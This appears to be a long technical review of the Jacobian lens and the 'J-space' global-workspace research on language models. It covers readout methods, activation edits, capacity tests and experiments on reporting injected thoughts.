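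A few position pairs or prompts can have extremely large Jacobians and dominate the mean. Taking the median of each matrix entry across prompts, or discarding the outliers, limits their influence.

These choices made little difference on Sonnet 4.5. Using the mean and the penultimate layer recovered slightly more intermediate concepts, and freezing attention sometimes gave directions with a larger effect on the output.

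In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined which position pairs contribute to the average in Qwen3-8B, an open model from their employer, Alibaba. They measured the size of each pair's Jacobian and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour. Others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones.

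Yan and colleagues then refitted the lens using only part of the data and counted the layer-and-position cells in which a known intermediate concept reached the top ten. The ordinary lens averaged 18.7 cells over six kinds of task. Keeping only the largest 20% of pairs raised the count to 22.1, but keeping only the largest 1% lowered it to 16.5. A lens fitted only to the effects of positions on themselves still reached 17.1, so the present position accounts for much of what the J-lens finds in this model. On multi-hop questions, however, the count fell from 16.6 to 13.3 with the present-only lens, but was 16.8 with a lens that left out those present-position effects. This is what we would expect if later positions pick up the intermediate step, though they tested one model and give no error bars. Their count also rises when a lens shows the right concept in more places, even if the lens also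 shows concepts the model isn't using.

### Comparison with the older lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, covering multi-hop questions, word associations, multilingual text, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typing errors. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that the researchers know in advance and that is neither in the prompt nor the predicted next token, so a lens can't score by repeating the input or anticipating the output.

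A concept counted as recovered at k if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, at one chosen position. A single score combined the recovery rates for many values of k, with 1 meaning that the lens always ranks the concept first. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-hop questions and associations but substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the readout position was a full stop or a line break and the next token revealed little about the concept.

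The lenses give different results on a multi-hop prompt whose answer is "red" and whose unstated intermediate step is "Mars". In successive layers, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but below 58% of the model's depth it gives fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% of the depth onwards, with "Mars" ranked lower in some layers.

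To find out whether the model uses these directions, the team removed each lens's vector for the intermediate concept from the residual stream. They measured the change in the output with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q over tokens:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(token) · log(p(token) / q(token))

The divergence is zero when the distributions match and grows as they move apart. On multi-hop tasks, removing the J-lens direction caused about twice the divergence of removing either of the others. A direction that carries more of the activation, for any reason, will cause more divergence when it is removed, so this result doesn't yet show that the J-lens direction matches the concept better. Swapping one concept for another is a more specific test. In models of three sizes, swaps along J-lens directions produced the answer that fits the new concept substantially more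 often than swaps along the other two.

Through most of the network, the J-lens was the worst at predicting the model's next token, with predictions further from the model's output than even the logit lens's. The tuned lens, which is trained for this task, did best at every depth. Gurnee and colleagues call the J-lens's poor prediction "a feature rather than a defect", because the directions that best anticipate the output were not the ones that best revealed or changed the computation leading to it. The recovery and exchange results support that view, but poor prediction alone would not, since a lens that returned random words would also predict badly.

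It may seem odd that the two lenses differ so much when each amounts to little more than one matrix per layer. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the difference to causation, because the tuned lens learns from correlations while the J-lens measures effects. Yan and colleagues show that the contrast is less absolute than it sounds. Suppose the later outputs are a function f of the activation h alone, and h follows a Gaussian distribution. Then the average Jacobian is exactly the slope of the best linear prediction of those outputs:

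E[∂f/∂h] = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side contains only correlations. In a real model, later outputs also depend on other positions, which often hold related information, so a linear prediction would attribute some of their influence to h. The Jacobian excludes that influence because it measures the effect of changing h alone. Real activations also aren't Gaussian, and in Qwen3-8B the resulting error was larger in layers further from the output, which may help explain the J-lens's noisy early readouts.

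The two lenses also have different targets, since the tuned lens predicts only the token at the current position. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix has almost no effect, and its advantage over the logit lens comes from its learned offset. The offset is the same for every input, so at those depths the tuned lens predicts better without extracting more information from the activation.

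### How a readout can mislead

Like the logit lens, the J-lens can only output single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot". A fragment can also be ambiguous. When Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth, which fits "black hole" but would also fit "black coffee". Some abstract ideas may be spread over so many tokens that no single token ranks high. Gurnee and colleagues think this explains some of their failed edits, because an edit can't replace a concept if the lens vector doesn't match the model's direction for it.

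A readout also doesn't show how its concepts are related, although Gurnee and colleagues think models may assign roles to concepts or combine them into relations. The words are ranked only by how strongly they score, so their order doesn't show this structure either. *J-Space* adds that several entries may be translations or near-synonyms of one idea, and that a word with two meanings may stand for either.

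At some positions and layers, the top tokens make no sense. The team doesn't know whether these come from noise in the averaging, concepts that lack a single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise, and they haven't measured how often it happens. This makes it risky to pick out examples after the fact. A readout of ten tokens at each of 25 layers for a 100-token prompt contains 25,000 entries, and somebody looking for signs of deception could probably find a suggestive word among them. Choosing the position, layers and target words beforehand, as in the six prompt sets, avoids this problem.

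### Concepts longer than one token

Extending the J-lens to phrases is difficult because the model generates them one token at a time. To find what makes it likely to generate "hole" in "black hole", one first has to supply "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried two ways to solve this problem.

Their template lens starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word without using it. The researchers run the model on these passages, average the activations at the final position to get μ_w, and compute

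t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Subtracting μ removes what the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. The resulting vector separates texts where the model is about to say w from other texts, and under the same Gaussian assumption as before it approximates a J-lens vector.

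In a test on 126 multi-hop prompts, the recovery rate of the J-lens fell sharply as the intermediate concept grew from one token to four, while that of the template lens stayed roughly constant. Swapping template vectors can also change the model's answer. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", but it answered "German" after the researchers swapped the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one. Swapping the vectors for the first token of each name did not have this effect.

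Because the template lens learns from what the model is about to output, it has some of the tuned lens's faults and sometimes shows the answer in early layers instead of the intermediate step. A few words also appear in its readouts almost regardless of the text, and the team filtered them out. Each word takes a few hundred forward passes, and someone has to choose the words in advance.

The oracle lens removes the need for a list. The researchers train one model, the reconstructor, to turn any phrase into a template-like vector, then freeze it. They use reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases whose vectors add up to roughly a given activation. In Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, these sums explained an average of 31% of the variance in held-out activations, after the activations were rescaled to even out their spread. While the model was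 reading code with a bug, the oracle lens produced "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the mistake. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this method invents less than natural-language autoencoders do, because the frozen reconstructor can't adapt to made-up descriptions, but they don't report a direct comparison.

Gong and colleagues developed the Concept Lens, a method that needs less compute and doesn't train extra models. It treats high-ranking J-lens tokens as possible first tokens of a concept and has the model complete them with the original prompt in context. It then puts each candidate into a fixed text, which consists of an instruction to remember the concept followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris. The method subtracts the usual activations from those on the Paris sentence to get a vector for the candidate, then compares that vector with the activation under study.

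To check these vectors, the team took 500 single-token words, split each one in two ("air" and "port"), and derived a vector from the pieces. Of the 500 original J-lens directions, the closest to the derived vector was that of the original word at least 98% of the time on all five models tested. Using only the first piece, or averaging the two, was right at most 67% of the time.

On 2,400 multi-hop prompts per model, the complete method put the right phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. The rate rose to 54.5% when the method used the R-lens, a variant that changes the rules for backpropagation. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* explains that the rules were changed because errors probably build up as the calculation works backwards through many layers. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the top-ten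 rate was between 80% and 99%, depending on the model and the lens, so most failures occurred because the method never proposed the phrase.

The proposal step doesn't by itself show that the concept is in the activation, because the models can often infer the concept from the question. Given the prompt and the correct first token, they completed the phrase correctly 89.9% of the time. The case that the activation contains the concept therefore depends on the comparison step and on edits. Gong and colleagues found that exchanging the derived vectors moved the models' answers in the expected direction.

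### Code and open models

Anthropic has released code for fitting and applying the J-lens, along with the prompts from its experiments. People can also try the method on open models at Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models. Lin and Chanin (2026) report in *Welcome to the J-Space* that by 10 July 2026 the site offered interactive lenses for 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, and ready-made lens files for 36 models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They warn that exchanges easily overshoot in smaller models and work better on fewer layers. A separate collection, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, has matching J-lens and R-lens files for several Qwen and Gemma models, including one with 122 billion parameters.

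These lenses were not all fitted with the same settings. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, another interactive demonstration, recommends about 100 prompts for a first attempt, but the released lenses it uses were fitted on 1,000. Many independent fits use Wikipedia text, and the DeepSeek lens skips the first 16 positions of each sequence. Such differences mattered little in Sonnet 4.5, but nobody has shown that this holds for every small model. Two people who report different readouts from the same model should therefore compare settings first.

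*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* includes two checks that anyone writing their own implementation can run. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, should reproduce the logit lens exactly. The computed derivatives should also match the effect of changing an activation by a tiny amount and rerunning the model. The GPT-2 implementation passed both checks, with a largest relative error of less than one in a million on the second. The replication still failed, so correct code does not guarantee useful readouts from a given model.

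## Separating workspace content from the rest of an activation

A readout ranks every token in the vocabulary, so it always has a top entry, even when an activation holds nothing the model could put into words. Separating J-space content from the rest of an activation requires an exact definition of the J-space and a procedure for finding the point in it nearest to a given activation.

### Why the J-space is not an ordinary subspace

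A plane through the origin of three-dimensional space is a subspace. Adding any two points on the plane gives another point on it, and every point off the plane has a single nearest point on it. If the lens vectors spanned only such a plane, a single projection would separate an activation's workspace content from the rest.

But each token has its own lens vector, and a model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues report that the lens vectors typically span the entire residual stream, so a weighted sum of them can reproduce any activation exactly. If every such sum counted as J-space, J-space would include every activation in full.

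Activations do differ in how many lens vectors it takes to approximate them well. The definition therefore sets a limit, k, on how many vectors a sum may use. The J-space is the set of all points of the form

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_k v_k, with every weight w at least zero

where v₁ to v_k are any k of the lens vectors. For one particular choice of k vectors, these sums fill a cone, a wedge that starts at the origin and widens outwards. The J-space is the union of all these cones.

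Suppose a model has just two lens vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). With k = 1, the J-space consists of two rays, one along each vector. The point (1, 1) is the sum of a point on each ray but lies on neither, so the J-space is not a subspace. With k = 2, the J-space is the quarter of the plane between the rays. The point (−1, 0) is still outside, because reaching it would take a negative weight.

A positive weight can be read as the amount of a concept that is present, but it is hard to say what a negative amount of "rugby" would mean. Negative weights would also let near-synonyms cancel each other out, leaving a direction that stands for neither word. The formal definition in the appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes cones in its text, but its formula uses the full span of each set of k vectors, which allows negative weights and would include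 (−1, 0). The experiments use non-negative weights, and anyone reimplementing the method should do the same.

The team acknowledges that the choice of k is partly arbitrary. It used 16 to split concept vectors and 25 to split probes for unstated intermediate steps. It rarely goes above 25, roughly the number of lens vectors it found active at once. A larger k always gives a larger J-space, so a report of what percentage of a vector lies in the J-space is incomplete without k.

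J-space content shares the entries of the residual stream with everything else the model represents there, rather than having entries of its own. Dehaene and Naccache contrast this with the brain, where their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons. They say the brain may also use overlapping patterns to some extent, and they consider the difference important for neuroscience but largely irrelevant to what a machine can do.

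### Splitting an activation

The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder is the difference between the two. Finding the nearest point exactly would mean trying every set of k lens vectors. With 100,000 tokens and k = 25, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ sets. Gurnee and colleagues instead use gradient pursuit, an approximate method that builds up one set step by step:

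1. Treat the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Find the lens vector with the largest positive inner product with the remainder, and add it to the chosen set.
3. Adjust the weights of all the chosen vectors in the direction that shrinks the remainder fastest, without letting any weight fall below zero.
4. Subtract the new weighted sum from the activation to get a new remainder, and go back to step 2 until the set has k vectors.

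It would be simpler to take the k lens vectors with the largest inner products with the original activation. The trouble is that lens vectors for related words point in similar directions. Take the activation (1, 0, 0.6) and three lens vectors, each of length 1:

| Token | Lens vector | Inner product with the activation | Inner product after removing "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
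| dogs | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| bone | (0, 0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The two vectors with the largest inner products are "dog" and "dogs". Together they reproduce 74% of the activation's squared length, no more than "dog" does alone, and they miss "bone". Gradient pursuit also starts with "dog", but after it subtracts that vector's contribution, the remainder has zero inner product with "dogs". It therefore picks "bone" next and reproduces the activation exactly. With k = 1, it would have left "bone" in the remainder, so the choice of k also matters.

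Gurnee and colleagues use both methods. Their readouts rank tokens by score, including near-synonyms. To list the active concepts, they use gradient pursuit, which typically gives a less redundant set. To see which abilities suffer when J-space content is deleted, they remove the ten most strongly active lens vectors at each position. If several of those vectors correspond to variants of one word, the deletion removes fewer than ten ideas, and a task the model can still do might depend on J-space content that remains.

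Gradient pursuit also has a weakness, because it commits to the best match at each step. The team found that in layers where a concept is still forming, the method may select a related token, then select the right one only a few layers later. For example, while Sonnet 4.5 was computing 4 + 17 as part of a longer sum, the chosen vectors included "twent", "26" and "29" as well as "21".

The distance from an activation to the J-space also gives the team a way to compare the J-space with other candidates for the workspace, such as one that includes vectors for whole phrases. If d_F(x) is the distance from activation x to candidate F, the difference between F and another candidate G is

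Δ(F, G) = √(average over x of (d_F(x) − d_G(x))²)

where the average runs over activations that the model actually produces. Two candidates can be close by this measure even if they have no vectors in common. But a small Δ only means that they leave remainders of similar size. Suppose F is the ray along (1, 0), G is the ray along (0, 1), and the model only ever produces activations with two equal positive numbers. Then Δ is zero, although F and G account for entirely different halves of every activation.

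### How much of an activation belongs to the J-space

Even a meaningless set of vectors can reproduce part of an activation if the set is large enough. With 100,000 random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the best match typically covers about 0.2% of an unrelated vector's squared length, and the best 25 together cover 3% to 4%. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compare the lens vectors with an equally large set of random directions. They add lens vectors until the next one would improve the reconstruction by less than a random direction would, and call the number added the occupancy.

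Occupancy is near zero in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers and levels off at about 25 in the workspace layers. The figure of 25 is a median for one position at one layer, and it varies with the text. At that occupancy, the chosen lens vectors explain at most 10% more of the activation's variance than the random directions do, so most of what the model represents is outside the J-space by this measure.

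Random directions may be too easy a comparison. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a lens vector that lies along one of these high-variation directions will score higher than a random one whether or not its token means anything in context. A stricter control would use random directions with the same overall pattern of variation as the activations. If this lowered the occupancy, some of the 25 vectors would have reflected how activations vary in general.

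The share is also small for vectors that stand for a single nameable concept. The team made each concept vector by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. With k = 16, the J-space component accounted for a median of 6–7% of a concept vector's variance.

A share of variance is a share of squared length, which makes the component sound smaller than it is. If a concept vector has length 1 and 6.5% of its variance lies in the J-space, the two parts have these lengths:

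J-space component: √0.065 ≈ 0.25

remainder: √0.935 ≈ 0.97

The J-space component is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, and the remainder is almost as long as the whole. (The lengths add up to more than 1 because the two parts are at right angles.)

To test what the J-space part and the remainder of an activation each do, Gurnee and colleagues rescaled both to the same length. If they had inserted each at its natural size, the remainder would have moved the activation nearly four times as far, and any larger effect it had might have been due to size alone. According to Anthropic's summary, J-space patterns are smaller than other representations but still drive the model's performance on tasks that need them.

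However, rescaling changes what the test measures. Bringing both parts up to the length of the full concept vector enlarges the J-space component about fourfold but the remainder by only 3%. The comparison then shows which direction has more effect for a given length, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural strength. To measure that, a researcher has to remove or clamp one part at its original size.

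The remaining 93% of a concept vector may include facts and associations that the model stores with the concept, as well as workspace content that single tokens can't express. The oracle lens's phrases explained a larger share of variance than single tokens did, but that result came from a different model and used rescaled activations, so the two shares can't be compared directly.

### What lies outside

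To see what kinds of information are in and outside the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders, whose features don't depend on the J-lens. They passed each feature's direction through the lens to get a score for every token, then measured how much a few tokens stood out. Their statistic, which they call lens-kurtosis, is

κ = (average of z⁴) − 3

where z is the number of standard deviations between a token's score and the mean. Scores that follow a bell curve give a κ of zero. Because the fourth power magnifies extremes, five tokens out of 100,000 that score 25 standard deviations above the mean are enough to raise κ to about 19.

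One feature, active in text about numeric constraints and ranges, had a κ of 20.9, higher than 99.9% of features. Its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages, and it was active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model was not about to write "limit". Some low-κ features appeared to track the loop variable in a countdown loop (κ = 0.3), the first digit of a page range in a citation (0.5), and section headers in academic papers (0.3), but their top tokens were unrelated to these. Most low-κ features were similarly about syntax or bookkeeping.

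A feature can also have a high κ because it makes the model write a particular word immediately. The team excluded such features if the actual next token was among their top ten lens tokens in more than 10% of the places where they were most active. After this exclusion, the proportion of features aligned with the J-space peaked at about 15%. The aligned features were active less often than average, at least in the second half of the workspace layers, but their activations were stronger.

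This supports the claim that the J-space leaves out most of what the model represents, although the 15% depends on the team's threshold for κ and on the vocabulary. A feature for an abstract idea that is spread thinly over many tokens would also have a low κ, and you could tell it apart from a bookkeeping feature only by reading the texts that activate it. The team notes that SAE features may also mix content that belongs in the J-space with content that doesn't.

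### Does it really hold 25 ideas?

Dehaene and Naccache objected that 25 active concepts is too many for a good parallel with the human workspace. Most estimates put human working memory at around three or four items, and a workspace with room for 25 might not force tasks to compete as they do in people. They suspected that the method inflates the number, because several tokens can describe different aspects of one object or scene. They suggested that the contents might be better seen as a single "state of mind".

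Butlin and colleagues warn that a count of lens vectors could be too high or too low. A vocabulary may have separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", so the count could include one concept several times. The workspace may also contain concepts with no token of their own, such as a sheepdog or a dog as the one performing an action, and the count would miss these. Occupancy therefore doesn't give even an upper limit on the number of ideas.

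A more direct approach is to give the model a known number of ideas and see how many appear. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 read comma-separated lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a list word as present if it ranked in the top 25 of the readout in any workspace layer.

When the words in the list were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any comma. That number stayed about the same as the list grew, with older words dropping out as new ones came in. Only one or two were present at any single layer, so the higher total comes from different words being present at different layers at the same position.

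Lists of related words gave a different result. After the single word "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Within the first few items of a one-category list, nearly all 80 words counted as present, including those the model hadn't reached yet. Since the model can't be remembering words it hasn't read, the team concludes that it represents the category, and that the lens shows this as many individual members of the category. This is plausible because the lens vectors overlap, so anything that points towards animals in general will raise the scores of many animal words. The count can get close to 80 only because it combines layers, since at most 25 words can be in the top 25 at any one layer.

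The team then changed the category partway through a list. When eight animals were followed by colours, colour words dominated the readout after the first colour, and most of the animals were gone. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category appeared at the start of its block, stayed until the end, and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. Individual words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them while the category stayed the same, so their disappearance depended much more on the change of category than on how many words the model had read since.

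In notes added after these results, Dehaene and Naccache accept that the J-space holds many tokens but only around six coherent ideas. This is closer to the human figure, but the two numbers measure different things. People lose items from working memory within seconds and can't look up a word they've forgotten from a list. A language model can retrieve the word through attention, so it has little need to keep it active. The list experiment measures how much the model loads while reading, and the model might hold more if a task required it.

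### Holding a concept while doing arithmetic

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test for competition. In people, doing one demanding task can delay awareness of something else by hundreds of milliseconds. If the J-space is a limited resource, two things held in it at once should interfere with each other.

In Gurnee and colleagues' version, the model copied a fixed sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on two other things. These were either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or a concept and a calculation, such as citrus fruits and 3² − 2. The researchers took the tokens of the copied sentence where one of the two was in the top ten of the readout, and measured how often the other was in the top ten too. For comparison, they took the second measurement from a separate prompt that gave only one of the instructions. This shows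 how often the two would coincide if neither affected the other.

| Held at the same time | Both present at the same token | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46% | 53% |
| A concept and a computed answer | 9% | 29% |

Two concepts appeared at the same tokens about as often as chance predicts, but a concept and a computed answer rarely did. In one example, fruit words filled the readout at the token "ook" in "crookedly", while the answer to the calculation appeared at the token "on".

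Taking turns in this way made the contents only somewhat less likely to appear in the lens's top five. The largest drop was for the computed answer, which appeared there somewhere in the copied sentence in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the calculation was the only extra task. The model never had to write the answer down, so this drop doesn't establish that it calculated less accurately.

Dehaene and Naccache take the result as a sign of limited capacity but think it is still unclear whether the limits resemble human ones. Two concepts fit at one token but a concept and a calculation mostly don't, so the number of ideas alone would not predict this pattern. Task difficulty also seems to matter, but simple sums and lists of fruit are too narrow a range to show how much more capacity harder tasks use.

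## Testing whether content can be reported and held on request

A readout can show that "soccer" is active in a model just before the model names soccer, but researchers have to edit that activity to find out whether the report depends on it.

### Four ways to edit an activation

Steering adds a multiple of a concept's vector v to an activation h:

h_new = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit, and the researcher chooses the layers and token positions. Ablation removes whatever h has along v:

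h_new = h − (h·v / v·v) v

To exchange one concept for another, Gurnee and colleagues use a coordinate swap. It needs two lens vectors, v_s for the source concept (the one to replace) and v_t for the target. With these as the columns of a matrix V, and V⁺ for its pseudoinverse, the swap is:

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The two numbers in c are the coefficients of v_s and v_t in the part of h that lies in the plane they span. The function σ swaps these coefficients, and the part of h orthogonal to both vectors stays the same.

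Suppose v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2.3, 0.4, 1). Then c = (2, 0.5), because 2v_s + 0.5v_t = (2.3, 0.4, 0), which matches h except in the third number. After the swap, the activation contains 0.5 of the source and 2 of the target, and the third number is unchanged, so h_new = (1.7, 1.6, 1).

Measuring each concept's strength by its inner product with h would be simpler, but here it gives 2.3 for the source and 1.7 for the target, which makes them look almost equally strong. The vectors overlap, so a strong source also raises the reading for the target. An edit that used 2.3 and 1.7 as the strengths to swap would produce (2.06, 0.88, 1), which still contains 1.4 of the source and only 1.1 of the target.

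The overlap between v_s and v_t also affects ablation. Removing v_s from the same activation leaves (0, 0.4, 1), and the inner product with v_t falls from 1.7 to 0.32. Ablating "soccer" could therefore also weaken the readout of "rugby".

The last edit, clamping, deals with the possibility that later layers rebuild or pass on a concept by another route. The researcher records the coordinates c_clean in an unedited run, then restores them during the edited one:

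h_new = h + V(c_clean − V⁺h)

If some other edit stops working under the clamp, its effect depended on a change in those coordinates.

All four edits depend on the accuracy of the vectors they use. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, expects errors in the lens vectors to matter more for edits than for readouts. If a vector is slightly wrong, ablating it leaves part of the concept behind. A researcher can compensate by subtracting more than was there, but this also pushes the activation further along the incorrect part of the vector. Doubling the strength of a swap carries the same risk. In the example above, it would leave the source at −1 and the target at 3.5.

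### Naming a silent choice

The simplest test of reporting is to ask the model to think of an item from a category and then name it in one word. Gurnee and colleagues used fourteen categories, including sports, languages, countries and animals. When Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer" for a sport, "Soccer" was already prominent in the readout at the colon just before the answer. After the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every token position, the model answered "Rugby".

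They also compared how the readout and the model's output scores ranked ten candidate answers in each category. The two rankings were usually highly correlated, and the correlation grew towards the end of the workspace layers. For the swaps, they chose targets that were not among the model's ten most likely answers. The target reached the top five in 88% of trials, which is a looser standard than becoming the model's actual answer.

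A readout taken right before the answer may show only the word the model is about to output, so it doesn't establish that the model chose earlier. Seven other prompts give some evidence that the model can choose earlier. In these, the user asks the model to think of an item but not reveal it yet. The item the model later named was already at or near the top of the readout somewhere in the user's message. This was typically not the case in the base model, the version before training as an assistant. But seven prompts are a small sample, and without an edit to the early representation, they can't show that it determined the later answer.

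### How much follows from the definition

An obvious objection to the naming test is that the lens vector for "Rugby" is defined as the direction that makes the model more likely to say "Rugby" on average, so it is unsurprising that strengthening it has that effect. Gurnee and colleagues accept that some such relationship follows from how the vector is constructed. Dehaene and Naccache, who are sympathetic to the work, call reportability "the very thing the J-space was built to capture".

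The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026), in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, takes the objection much further. He describes the lens as a measure of reportability spread across many contexts, and thinks reasoning and generalisation accompany reportability anyway, so finding them in the J-space adds little. He points out that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of output, recovers much of the same structure. He also objects that the team excludes the last layers, where the readout is mostly the output, from the workspace. The team itself calls this boundary somewhat post hoc.

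Hoel mainly objects to inferring consciousness from these results. If a theory equates being conscious of something with being able to report it, and reports are also the evidence for consciousness, then the evidence can never contradict the theory, which would be a serious problem for it. But the claim that a model has a functional workspace makes predictions that could fail, for instance if information outside the J-space could drive reports just as well.

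Gurnee and colleagues tested that possibility by repeating the naming test with the concept vectors they had made without the lens. From each vector, they used either the J-space component or the remainder, rescaled in both cases.

| Directions used for the swap | Target reaches the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders of the concept vectors | 5% |
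| Remainders, with the relevant lens coordinates clamped | 0% |

The concept vectors came from an independent source, but the split relies on the lens. It removes the lens vectors that best fit a concept vector, which for rugby would normally include the one for "Rugby" itself. The remainder therefore has little average tendency to make the model say the word, so some of the gap between 59% and 5% results from the method itself.

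The rest of the gap reflects how the model works. The lens averages over ordinary text, so it can miss effects that occur only in particular contexts, such as a request to name a silent choice. The remainder contains most of a concept vector's variance, which is probably enough to tell rugby from soccer. Later layers could have turned that information into a word when the prompt asked for one, but they rarely did.

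The fall to zero under the clamp is weaker evidence than it seems, because the clamp applies at every layer. In the last few layers, the lens vectors nearly coincide with the directions that set each word's output score. Clamping there could stop the remainder from raising the score for "Rugby", whatever route the remainder had taken through the earlier layers. Clamping only the middle layers would better test whether that route goes through the workspace.

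The objection limits what the naming test can prove. It is much weaker when the edited word differs from the output, as when swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the number of legs the model gives, or when an instruction changes the readout without changing what the model writes.

### Reporting an injected thought

Another way to test report is to put a concept into the model and ask whether it notices anything. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, developed this test on earlier Claude models. (Lindsey also supervised the J-space research, so the two studies are not independent.)

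Lindsey made concept vectors for 50 random words with "Tell me about" prompts, the method that the J-space team later used. The prompt in each test told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identified the thought correctly. If the concept came first, the model might just be noticing something odd in its own text. In one such failure, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as feeling like its "typical amphitheaters", and only then said that it had detected a thought about amphitheaters.

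Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one.

Two controls address simpler explanations. The vectors might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". The share of "yes" answers did not rise. The model might also claim a detection because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept. A variant of the prompt removed that incentive by letting the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18%.

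Even so, most trials failed. The model often missed weak injections, and strong ones could make it incoherent or absorbed in the concept. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean was calm. It also reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials with large random vectors, which stood for no known concept, so some detections may be responses to any disturbance. Lindsey warns that the mechanism could be shallow and narrowly specialised, and that much of what the model says about how a thought feels may be made up. Hoel suspects that proper controls would show the result isn't introspection, and says other interpretations fit the data better, but he doesn't develop the point in his essay on the J-space.

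Gurnee and colleagues changed the test in two ways. They began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name it. They also injected the concept only into the user's message, whereas Lindsey had continued the injection throughout the response. Without any injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". "Elephant" was also high in the readout at a comma in the user's message, which suggested to the team that the model was partly drawing its answer from J-space content at positions in that message.

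To test whether the model could report injected content, researchers added a single lens vector to the user's message, repeating this for 100 different concepts. The model named the injected concept in most trials. When the concept was "lightning", the word became likely when the model had to name its thought, but not earlier in the response, so the vector doesn't simply push the model to say "lightning" at every opportunity.

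This version is an easier test of introspection than the original. Lindsey imagines a model that has begun a sentence with "I am thinking about" and then completes it with "love" because someone has stimulated the neurons for that word. That model need not have recognised anything about its own state before producing the word. An answer that starts with a ready-made claim of detection has the same weakness. The result shows that the model can retrieve a concept from earlier positions when it needs it for a report, which meets the reportability criterion, but it doesn't show that the model noticed an intrusion. For the same reason, its success rate can't be compared with the 20% for Opus 4.1.

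When the team injected parts of concept vectors instead, the J-space components produced nearly as many correct reports as the lens vectors. The remaining parts produced few, even at several times the strength, and almost none under the clamp. In an unreviewed forum comment, Viswanath describes a similar result from synthetic injections, in which the model named only the concept inside the J-space. He also found that reportability changed smoothly as he varied the rank of the J-space, which suggests there may be no natural cutoff between reportable and unreportable content.

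Lindsey also tested whether models report an injected word because the vector makes them hallucinate that the word was in their input. When Lindsey injected an unrelated word's vector over the tokens of a sentence, all the models did better than chance at naming the "thought" while also copying out the sentence correctly, which is evidence against this explanation.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected a "bread" vector before the reply, the model answered that the word was intentional. The injection worked best at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, so the two kinds of report probably rely on different mechanisms. A single workspace could still supply both, since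 it extends over many layers, but this result is a reason not to assume it does.

### Holding a thought while copying a sentence

To test whether Sonnet 4.5 could control what it held in mind, Gurnee and colleagues had it copy the sentence about the painting while thinking about only one other thing. When that thing was citrus fruits, "orange" ranked first at a range of layers in the readout at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly", and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. At other layers, the readout gave "imagine", "thinking" and "focused", which describe the side task rather than its content.

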